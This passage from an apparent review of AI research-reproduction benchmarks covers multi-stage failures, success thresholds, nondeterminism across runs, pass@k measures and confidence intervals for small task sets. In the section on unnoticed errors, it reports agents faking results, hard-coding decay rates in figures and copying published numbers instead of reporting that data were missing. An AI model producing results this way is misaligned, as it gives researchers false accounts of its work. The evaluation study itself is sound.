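To separate the stages, Wu and colleagues looked at the 304 of 930 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution. These attempts had a mean validation score of 58.4%, compared with 42.9% across all attempts, so errors in earlier stages seem to explain part of the weakness in validation. Even in this group, only 53 attempts (17.4%) counted as full reproductions. The rate among the other 626 was 4.3%.

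The 17.4% is not quite the conditional rate that the product rule requires. An attempt can score 80% on modelling and still contain a single wrong parameter that ruins the result. Some of the 304 attempts had also already lost too much credit to pass 0.9, even with perfect validation. An attempt with exactly 80% on the first two stages can pass only if validation carries more than half of the weight.

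Two tasks show how good intermediate work can fail to produce the result. On a task about a smartphone antenna system, GPT-6-Astra and Opus 5 both ran working simulations and recovered several secondary results, such as the isolation between antenna elements, but neither reproduced the paper's main result on how well the antennas match their circuits. GPT-6-Astra had defined a critical length as a parameter but had not used it in the model. On a task about a device that couples light into a chip, Kimi-K3 had the highest modelling score of any agent, but its final simulation returned "not a number". GPT-6-Astra received full credit for execution on that task but only 41.9% for validation, because one of its coupling values was far too low.

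Full reproductions were also concentrated in a few tasks. The ten agents produced 80 of them on 22 tasks, and no agent completed any of the other 71. If all tasks had been equally difficult, agents with the same overall success rates would have left only about 38 tasks without a success. The average partial score ranged from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% on materials science, although those areas contain only five and four tasks. The overall 14% could therefore badly mislead a researcher, since an agent may be quite dependable on some kinds of experiment and almost useless on others.

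### How much depends on the threshold?

The gap between 59.1% and 14.0% partly reflects the threshold Wu and colleagues chose. A full reproduction must score above 0.9, so it can miss some requirements as long as it loses less than a tenth of the weighted credit. Of the 80 full reproductions, 27 scored below 80% on modelling or execution, which is possible when the weaker stage carries little weight in that task. Wu and colleagues report no other threshold, so their results do not show how much the 14.0% would rise if the threshold were 0.8.

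RECLAIM shows how much the choice of threshold can change the success rate. Salunkhe and colleagues count a run as a reproduction if it scores at least 8 out of 10, and as a partial result or better if it scores at least 6. On the 33 papers that required the agent to train a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored at least 6 on 22 papers (67%) but at least 8 on only 9 (27%).

The agents also look more alike at the higher threshold. The four agents' rates on those papers ranged from 27% to 70% at 6 or more, but from 15% to 27% at 8 or more. Better agents got much further, but often did not reach the published number.

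The appropriate threshold depends on how the researcher will use the work. A correct pipeline with a slightly inaccurate result is useful to someone who plans to finish the job, but checking whether a published number is right requires the last step. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell how many of these misses were the agent's fault, because no person had repeated the experiments on the same computers. Random seeds or different hardware could explain some of them.

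### What happens as agents have to do more of the work?

If agents leave work unfinished because many stages must all succeed, they should finish less often when they have to do more of the stages themselves. RECLAIM's reproduction rates appear to show this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41% of papers when everything was released (14 of 34), 27% when it had to train the model (9 of 33), and 12% when it also had to write the code (4 of 33).

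However, these are three different sets of papers, because Salunkhe and colleagues sorted papers by what the authors had released and did not withhold anything from the agents. Authors who release everything may also describe their experiments more carefully, or work on problems that are easier to reproduce. The fall from 41% to 12% could come from the extra work, from differences between the papers, or from both.

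The smaller difference, between 41% and 27%, could also be due to chance, since it is only 1.2 times its standard error. The difference between 41% and 12% is 2.7 times its standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce. For the other three agents, the rates with and without released models were within nine percentage points, and three of the four agents had a higher average score on the papers where they had to train the model themselves. Extra released files can even cause mistakes. Agents measured the wrong file or model in 18 of 136 attempts when everything was available, compared with 9 of 132 when trained models were missing.

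Kim, Wilf and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of extra work in *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025). Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, removes one to five functions from the released code of the same four machine-learning papers. The agent receives the remaining code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It must write the missing functions, run the experiments and report results within 5% of those from the original code on every test.

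When one function was missing, the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 36.5% of tasks. When two were missing, it succeeded on 9.6%. This is slightly below the roughly 13% ($0.365^2$) expected if success on each function were independent, but with 94 tasks the difference is small enough to be chance. With five missing, most models hardly ever succeeded.

One possible reason the clustering found on the other benchmarks does not appear here is that each missing function makes the others harder to write. With one function missing, an agent built on GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper as with it (34.1% against 35.3%), because the surrounding code often showed what the function should do. As more code was removed, the agent relied more on the paper, and without it the agent failed completely once four functions were missing. In terms of the product rule, the chance of writing the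 second function correctly depends on how much of the original code remains.

This comparison is less confounded than RECLAIM's, but some confounds remain. The average number of tests that an agent must pass rises from 6.1 with one function missing to 8.7 with two and 11.6 with five. The mix of papers also shifts, because larger projects have more possible pairs. One project supplies 39% of the single functions but 54% of the pairs. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about current agents.

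SocSci-Repro-Bench is at the easy end of the range. Its agents had the complete data and code, and Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that exactly matched the published ones in three manual runs, apart from ten questions that the available data could not answer. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 fully reproduced 78.0% of papers. That figure is for agents working with materials known to be sound, which many published studies lack.

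*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the text of a physics paper and instructions on what to produce, so they had to write all the code themselves. Its 30 tasks come from 11 areas of physics, and each of six agents attempted every task three times. The overall score weights accurate data at 60%, correct code at 30%, and understanding the method and delivering all the required files at 5% each.

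The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% on understanding, 43% on code, 21% on data and 92% on delivering the files, for an overall score of 34%. A run counted as a complete success only if it scored above 90% on all four, and no agent achieved this on any task. This rule is stricter than PaperBenchX's, under which a high score on one stage can offset a low score on another. Thirty tasks are too few to establish that the true success rate is zero, and newer models might succeed on some of them.

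### Errors that nobody notices

Many of the failures in PRBench came from small mistakes that did not stop the program. In one task, an agent left out a step before a Fourier transform, which shifted a simulated light pulse 500 femtoseconds from its correct position. The output covered only the expected time window, so it was almost empty. Qiu and colleagues found that agents rarely worked backwards from a strange result to its cause or tested their code on a simple case with a known answer.

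Sometimes agents produced a result without doing the work behind it. In a PRBench task on a quantum simulation, the agent wrote most of the simulation but drew the required figures from formulas with hard-coded decay rates. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the original paper to the materials, Claude Code's accuracy on the ten questions that the data could not answer fell from 100% to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the data were missing. A grader that checked only for a plausible final number could have counted such cases as finished.

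In RECLAIM, the most common mistake was to write a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of 400 attempts, 38 of them on papers without released code. In successful runs where the agent had to rebuild a method, it typically checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before starting the heavy computation. Short trial runs were less closely tied to success, presumably because a trial shows that code runs but gives little evidence that it is right. They appeared in 62% of successful runs and 49% of failed ones.

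This evidence is only a correlation, and papers that report useful intermediate numbers may be easier to reproduce for other reasons. A direct test would be to run the same agent on the same papers with and without an instruction to check each component, and compare how often it reaches the published result.

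## Why does the same agent succeed on one run and fail on the next?

A failed run does not prove that an agent cannot do a task. On ARE-bench's CylindFormer task, an agent met all 20 requirements in one run and altered the paper's method in another, although the request and the project folder were the same. Some of this variation comes from randomness in the model's output, and some comes from the software that serves the model, the tools the agent uses and the experiments it launches.

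### Random sampling of tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The serving software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the highest-scoring token. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

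$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at 0 it always does. Evaluators therefore often set the temperature to 0, hoping to get the same output every time.

At higher temperatures, two runs soon differ. Even if they had a 99% chance of matching at each token, only 37% of pairs would still be identical after 100 tokens ($0.99^{100}$), and an agent usually writes far more than that. Users of many current systems cannot prevent this by lowering the temperature, because providers of reasoning models do not let them change it, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

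### Rounding errors and batches

At temperature 0 there is no random draw, but the token scores can still change slightly from run to run. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can determine which one scores higher.

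The order of the operations can change because a server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and its software may split up the arithmetic differently depending on how many requests the batch contains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a GPU performs the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gives exactly the same answer each time. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a calculation can be perfectly repeatable for one batch and still give a different result when the same request lands in another. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies varying server load as the main reason nearly all services give varying output. An agent's next step can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even at temperature 0.

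Hardware and number formats also affect how much runs vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token varied when a model answered the same question under different conditions. This probability generally varied more on four GPUs than on two, and less with larger batches. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed most of the variation. These small shifts also occur at higher temperatures, where, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), they may affect performance by changing the probabilities used to sample each token.

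Engineers can remove both sources of randomness. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the serving program SGLang whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch. This version also accepts a random seed for each request, which makes sampled output repeatable. The changes slow SGLang by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version.

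The method works for people who run an open model on their own machines, but customers of a hosted service do not control how the provider batches requests. The method makes a run repeatable but no more likely to succeed. If an agent solves a task with one seed in three, fixing the seed just repeats whichever outcome that seed produces.

### Timing, tools and the experiments themselves

An agent also reads what its tools return, which can change between runs. A website may update a page, or a download may time out. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks outside research code: GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, many of which require web browsing, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They found that the agents' use of time and computing varied more from run to run on GAIA than on τ-bench, and they attribute this to GAIA's changing web content and external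 tools.

When a task has a time limit, an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next because it ran more slowly. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one hour to repair or complete scientific simulation code. Between the 20th and 60th minutes, the success rate of Qwen3.8 Max rose by 30.2 percentage points, while that of OpenAI's Astra rose by 2.0. An agent that often finishes close to the limit is more likely to fail because the server is slow that day. Geng and colleagues give serving speed as one reason not to read much into small differences between agents.

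Research code adds another source of randomness because its experiments can vary, so an agent can write the same correct code twice and get different numbers. Training a neural network usually starts from random values and goes through the data in random order. Some simulations draw random numbers, and others magnify tiny rounding differences until the results no longer match.

Variation between trainings hardly mattered in the TAMI example from RECLAIM, because all five came within 0.03 points of the target. Results vary more in other experiments. Suppose results from correct code follow a bell curve centered on the published number, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the grader accepts anything within 1 point. A single training would pass 68% of the time, while the average of five would pass 97% of the time. An agent that trains only once to save computing time would fail nearly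 a third of the time even though its code is correct. It might also respond to an unlucky result by searching for a bug that doesn't exist.

Graders can make some allowance for this. ScienceIDE normally compares each output value $c$ with a reference value $r$ and accepts it if

$$|c-r| \le a + \rho|r|$$

where $a$ is an absolute tolerance and $\rho$ a relative one. For some simulations, no tolerance is wide enough to accept every valid run and still reject a faulty one. The grader then compares more stable quantities, such as averages, distributions or quantities that the laws of physics conserve. Domain experts choose the tolerances, and a choice that is too strict makes a correct agent look inconsistent, while one that is too loose lets real errors through.

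### How one token can change the rest of a run

After each step, the scaffold adds the model's output and the tool's response to the context, which is the text the model reads before writing more. So if two runs differ by a single token, the probabilities of all later tokens differ too. If that token leads to a different command, the tool returns different information, and the runs diverge further.

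*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces this process in a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent, built on Qwen3-32B, had to change Paginator, the part of Django that divides long lists into pages, so that programmers could loop over the pages directly. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code.

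Both plans were reasonable, but they led to different commands. In the run where the agent planned to find the class, it guessed the file's location and searched only that file. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other run, the agent searched the whole directory, examined the code more closely and passed the tests.

Two runs of the same agent typically diverge early. With the model DeepSWE-preview and a simple scaffold, the median position of the first difference between two runs was token 5 at the model's recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were tokens 9 and 32. The first difference generally fell within the first 1% of the run, so temperature 0 delayed it only slightly.

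Two runs that split early can still both succeed, because many differences affect only the wording and different routes can lead to the same solution. Bjarnason and colleagues expect outcomes to vary more as runs get longer, because differences have more time to build up. They did not test this, and a longer run also gives the agent more chances to notice and correct a mistake.

### Ten repetitions of 500 software tasks

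To measure how much these differences affect benchmark scores, Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 general software tasks, not research-code tasks. In each task, the agent receives a report of a problem in an open-source project and must change the code so that automated tests pass.

The experiment tested all 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained for agentic coding) and Mistral's Devstral-2. All three are open models and smaller than today's leading systems, whose scores may vary more or less than theirs. One scaffold, nano-agent, is a minimal program by Bjarnason and colleagues. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it in training.

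The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten overall scores for each combination.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature (%) | Temperature 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
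| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The highest of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points above the lowest, depending on the combination. A team that ran DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent only once could have reported anything from 28.8% to 32.4%. If two agents' single-run scores differ by two or three points, the difference may be due to chance. The number of runs needed to find out depends on the size of the difference.

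Temperature 0 did not make the scores more stable in any of the six comparisons. The standard deviation stayed the same in two and rose in four. A standard deviation based on ten scores is imprecise, and none of the four increases is large enough to rule out chance, so they do not show that temperature 0 makes agents less stable.

Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score by 11.0 points with nano-agent and 15.2 points with R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's average barely changed. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to get repeatable results may therefore measure a weaker agent than the one people use and still get results that vary between runs.

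Scores varied both when Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own GPUs and when they used Mistral's hosted service for Devstral-2, so the variation did not come from a single provider or serving set-up. The experiment does not separate the effects of batching, timing and tool output. It also leaves out scaffolds that shorten or summarise the context during a run, as RECLAIM's does. A summary could drop some of the differences between two runs or introduce new ones.

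### At least one success, or success every time

An agent's overall score can stay fairly steady while its results on individual tasks change a lot. If an agent newly solves 30 tasks in its second pass through a benchmark but fails 30 that it solved before, its score doesn't change. To detect this, evaluators need to repeat each task and look at the results task by task, which is the purpose of pass@k and pass^k.

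Suppose an agent attempts a task $m$ times and succeeds $c$ times. One could choose $k$ of those runs at random and ask whether at least one succeeded, or whether all of them did. The estimators give the share of all possible choices for which the answer is yes:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $m$, so $m$ must be at least $k$. The fraction in the formula for pass@k is the share of those choices that contain only failed runs. Evaluators calculate both values for each task and average each over the benchmark.

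If an agent succeeds on three of five runs of a task and $k$ is 2, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Three pairs contain two successes, six contain one, and one contains none. So pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%. Squaring the 60% success rate would give 36% for pass^2, which is too high because it allows the same successful run to count as both attempts.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 from ten runs per task. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, pass@1 was 34.4%. Given five attempts, the agent would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% every time (pass^5). Five attempts would therefore include both successes and failures on 37.4% of tasks, even though the overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points.

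Nobody could have worked out the 15.5% from the 34.4%. If $p_i$ is the agent's chance of success on task $i$, and runs are independent, then

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^k$$

which depends on how the chances are spread across the tasks. If every task had the same 34.4% chance, pass^5 would be 0.5% ($0.344^5$) and pass@5 would be 88%. If the agent always solved the same 34.4% of tasks and never solved the others, both would be 34.4%. The real agent falls between these extremes, with some tasks it nearly always solves, some it nearly never solves, and many in between.

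Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Repeated attempts helped most when the same model ran with R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where pass@5 was 24.9 points higher than pass@1. The two scores would have been equal if temperature 0 had made every run identical.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful run. A programmer with good tests can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes. A researcher reproducing a paper can compare each result with the published number, although a match may still hide errors. A new experiment has no known answer, so five attempts may produce five different results with no easy way to choose between them. For that kind of work, pass@1 and pass^k are better measures of the agent's usefulness.

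### Mixed results on scientific code

ScienceIDE provides direct evidence that agents are inconsistent on research code. Geng and colleagues tested 15 agents on 85 difficult tasks from five simulation programs, which scientists use to model astrophysical gas flows, plasmas, oceans and the atmosphere. The agent had to repair a defect in 52 of the tasks and write missing code in the other 33. A run succeeded only if the resulting simulation agreed with reference results that the agent could not see.

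Fourteen of the agents made at least three valid attempts at every task. Geng and colleagues found both a success and a failure among the first three for 28.0% of agent-task pairs.

This share reveals how much outcomes vary. Let $p$ be the chance that a given agent succeeds at a given task. Three independent attempts all succeed with probability $p^3$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^3$, so they give a mixed result with probability

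$$1-p^3-(1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

If $3p(1-p)$ averages 0.280, then $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.093. The chance that two attempts at the same task disagree is $2p(1-p)$, because either one can be the success, and this averages 0.187. Rerunning one of these tasks once would therefore give the opposite outcome almost one time in five.

The calculation treats the three attempts as independent, with the same chance of success each time. It also gives only an average, which different patterns could produce. Agents might have an even chance of success in 37% of the combinations and a completely predictable result in the rest, or they might have a chance of about 10% or 90% in every combination.

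Geng and colleagues report separate counts for three agents. The last column of the table applies the same formula to each of them.

| Agent | Tasks with mixed results | Share of tasks (%) | Estimated chance that two attempts disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 8 of 85 | 9.4 | 6 |
| Kimi | 29 of 85 | 34.1 | 23 |
| Gemini | 33 of 85 | 38.8 | 26 |

Astra succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 59 of the 85 tasks, but this happened on only 8. It would therefore be much easier for a researcher to learn which of these tasks to give Astra than which to give Kimi or Gemini.

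Getting the same answer on repeated runs is weak evidence that the answer is right. Geng and colleagues used a language model to help review 358 attempts by Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On one task from the astrophysics program PLUTO, Astra changed a natural logarithm to a base-10 logarithm in all three attempts, in a routine that did not contain the defect. The same edit appeared in nine failed attempts across three PLUTO tasks, although the actual defects concerned three different quantities.

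The agents' own tests did not always reveal the mistake. On one of those three tasks, Astra repaired the real defect in one attempt and made the irrelevant edit in another. Both times, the agent tested its code by running the simulation twice, and the test passed because the results matched. Only the comparison with the hidden reference showed which edit was correct.

Attempts that made the same repair sometimes had different outcomes. In a chemistry task from the program Athena++, two of Astra's attempts corrected the code but left out four groups of required results, while four other attempts delivered all the results and passed. Incomplete attempts and wrong repairs both count as failures, although a researcher could fix the incomplete attempts much more easily.

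The 28.0% may not apply to everyday research work, because Geng and colleagues selected hard tasks, and agents would presumably succeed every time on many easier ones. The average also depends on which agents they tested, as the difference between Astra and Gemini shows.

### Has consistency improved along with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents built on these models attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks five times each. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where the provider allowed it. Both benchmarks use assistant or customer-service tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about research code.

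Their measure of outcome consistency uses $\hat p_t$, the share of successful runs on task $t$, and averages over $T$ tasks:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl[1-4\,\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)\bigr]$$

A task contributes 1 if all of its runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four out of five succeed, and 0.04 if three out of five succeed.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but consistency improved little. On Princeton University's results dashboard, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.795, while *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829. These consistency scores mean that GPT-5.2 succeeded on some runs and failed on others in roughly six to eight of the 26 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in five to seven. If GPT-5.2 had succeeded in all five runs of just one task where it had succeeded in three, its consistency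 score would have risen by more than the difference between the two models. The dashboard therefore shows a clear gain in accuracy, but the gain in consistency is too small to distinguish from chance.

The same formula can be applied to ScienceIDE's average of $p(1-p)$. Five runs understate the variation by a fifth on average. With that corrected, the 28.0% corresponds to an outcome consistency of about 0.70. Individual agents range from about 0.59 for Gemini to 0.90 for Astra. The benchmarks differ too much to rank the agents, but the range suggests that one agent's results are a poor guide to another's consistency.

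Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on outcome consistency. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. Part of the explanation could also be that weaker models fail more consistently. An agent that never solved anything would have a perfect outcome consistency of 1, so the measure needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

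The agents also varied in how they worked. They tended to use similar types of actions from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used was hard to predict, especially on GAIA. A researcher's review of one run may therefore not apply to the next, even when both succeed.

Sufficiently high accuracy would make inconsistency unimportant, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in principle in *New Paper*, their summary of an earlier draft, but they estimate that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before inconsistency stopped mattering for high-stakes work without supervision. The best result on ScienceIDE's hard tasks was only 67.1%.

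## What does a percentage from a few dozen tasks tell us?

Even if an agent behaved identically on every run, its score would depend on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. The number of tasks also limits how finely a score can distinguish between agents. In one pass through 20 tasks, each task counts for 5 percentage points, and in one pass through 93, each counts for about 1.1. On the 93 tasks in PaperBenchX, GPT-6-Astra fully reproduced 13 papers (13.98%) and Fable 5.1 reproduced 12 (12.90%), so two decimal places make a difference of one paper look more precise than it is.

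The most common formula for a confidence interval is unreliable on small benchmarks, especially when an agent succeeds on nearly all of the tasks or nearly none.

### The normal approximation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out what became a standard approach to uncertainty in language-model evaluations. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of questions, and estimates how far the score may lie from the average over the whole pool. If an agent succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ tasks, the 95% interval is

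$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Statisticians call this the normal or Wald interval. It relies on the fact that the average of many independent measurements scatters around the true value in a bell curve (the central limit theorem). For 10 successes in 20 tasks, the interval runs from 28% to 72%.

The formula works less well near 0% and 100%. For 19 successes in 20 tasks, it gives an interval from 85% to 105%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, the term under the square root is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, even though 20 successes don't prove that the agent never fails. The interval also shrinks to a single point when the agent fails every task.

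These cases are common for a very good or very bad agent. An agent with a true success rate of 95% will get a perfect score on 20 random tasks 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), and each time the normal interval will exclude the true rate. Over all possible outcomes, the 95% normal interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

### Wilson, exact and Bayesian intervals

The normal interval fails because it estimates the amount of scatter from the observed rate. An interval that E. B. Wilson published in 1927 avoids this. For every possible true rate $\theta$, it uses the scatter that $\theta$ itself would produce, and it keeps each $\theta$ for which the observed rate lies within $z$ standard errors:

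$$|\hat p-\theta| \le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

Here $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $\theta$, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 19 successes in 20 tasks, $\hat p$ is 0.95 and $z^2$ is 3.84, so the calculation is

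$$\frac{0.95+0.096\pm1.96\sqrt{0.002375+0.0024}}{1.192}=\frac{1.046\pm0.135}{1.192}$$

The Wilson interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%. It extends much further below the observed 95% than above it because a rate cannot exceed 100%. In the example of an agent with a true rate of 95%, the Wilson interval contains that rate 92% of the time.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the success rate at which an agent would get 19 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would get 19 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, but the interval is often wider than necessary.

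A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. Under a prior that makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, the rate follows a Beta$(1+S,\,1+n-S)$ distribution after $S$ successes in $n$ tasks, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes a variant, the Jeffreys interval, whose prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. A Bayesian interval also has a more direct meaning, which is that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the prior and the data.

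| Method | 19 of 20 tasks (%) | 20 of 20 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.4–104.6 | 100–100 |
| Wilson | 76.4–99.1 | 83.9–100 |
| Exact | 75.1–99.9 | 83.2–100 |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 76.2–98.8 | 83.9–99.9 |

The last three methods differ by little more than a percentage point, and none is perfect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the intended 95%, but fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 items and a true rate of 95%.

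The next table gives Wilson intervals for three observed rates.

| Tasks | 10% observed | 50% observed | 90% observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2–40% | 24–76% | 60–98% |
| 20 | 3–30% | 30–70% | 70–97% |
| 50 | 4–21% | 37–63% | 79–96% |
| 100 | 6–17% | 40–60% | 83–94% |
| 500 | 8–13% | 46–54% | 87–92% |

An agent that scores 50% on 20 tasks could have a true success rate on such work anywhere from below one-third to above two-thirds. Even with 100 tasks, the range is about 20 points wide.

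The $n$ in these formulas is the number of tasks. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) ran 50 tasks five times each and calculated a Wilson interval as if there were 250 tasks. At an observed rate of 50%, this narrows the interval from 37–63% to 44–56%. Repeating a task doesn't measure how the agent would do on a different one, and Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way.

### A standard deviation of zero on 20 tasks

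Lin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 95.00 ± 0.00 on ARE-bench's 20 data and environment tasks. The agent met every requirement of that stage on 19 of the 20 tasks in each of three rounds, so the standard deviation between rounds was zero. That zero is not a margin of error for the score, as the Wilson interval for 19 of 20 is 76% to 99%.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes an agent's average success rate on the tasks in a benchmark from its average on the wider population of tasks that the benchmark represents. More runs can make the estimate of the benchmark average as precise as needed. But even if an evaluator knew the agent's exact chance of success on each of the 20 tasks, its performance on other tasks would remain uncertain. Lin and colleagues' standard deviation and the Wilson interval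 differ because the standard deviation concerns the benchmark average and the interval concerns the average on the wider population.

Three identical scores are also weak evidence that the agent is consistent. The agent may have failed a different task each time. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each task would get the same score in all three rounds about 11% of the time, because only a few scores are likely. ARE-bench's results for seven models at seven stages include six standard deviations of exactly zero, one of them for Qwen3.8-27B on execution, where it passed only 39.39% of tasks.

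*cua-speedrun* (2026) compared results task by task on 50 general computer-use tasks, which do not involve research code. An agent built on OpenAI's Astra attempted each task five times. It received full credit all five times on 42 tasks, four times on two, and never on six. The agent was consistent across runs, but 50 tasks are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed on others. Solving 44 out of 50 gives a Wilson interval of 76% to 94%.

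### No successes in 30 tasks

Qiu and colleagues tested six agents on the 30 physics papers in PRBench, and none completely succeeded on any paper. A normal-approximation confidence interval would put each agent's true success rate at exactly 0%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals instead because many of the rates it reports are close to zero.

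There is also a simple rule for this case. If an agent's true success rate is $p$, it will fail on all of $n$ independent tasks with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For PRBench, $3/30$ gives 10%, and the full formula gives 9.5%. An agent that could reproduce one physics paper in eleven might therefore have scored zero. The Wilson and exact intervals have slightly higher upper limits, 11.4% and 11.6%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

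Each PRBench agent attempted every task three times, so one could also divide 3 by 90 runs and get an upper limit of 3.3%. That limit is valid for the agent's average success rate on those 30 tasks, but not for physics papers in general. Suppose an agent always succeeds on one type of paper, which makes up 5% of the field. A random sample of 30 papers would contain none of that type 21% of the time, and repeating the runs would then never show that the agent can succeed on it.

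The limits are much looser within a single field. PRBench has four quantum-optics tasks, and zero successes in four is compatible with a true rate of up to 53%. With its single task in mathematical physics, the limit is 95%. (The $3/n$ shortcut is too crude for such small numbers, so these limits come from the full formula.)

### Thirteen papers out of 93

PaperBenchX is larger than most benchmarks of this kind, but its top result is still imprecise. GPT-6-Astra succeeded on 13 of 93 tasks, which gives a Wilson interval of 8.4% to 22.5% for its true success rate on similar tasks. Fable 5.1 succeeded on 12, which gives almost the same range, 7.5% to 21.2%. Wu and colleagues correctly report that GPT-6-Astra had the highest score on these tasks, but one more success for Fable 5.1 would have produced a tie.

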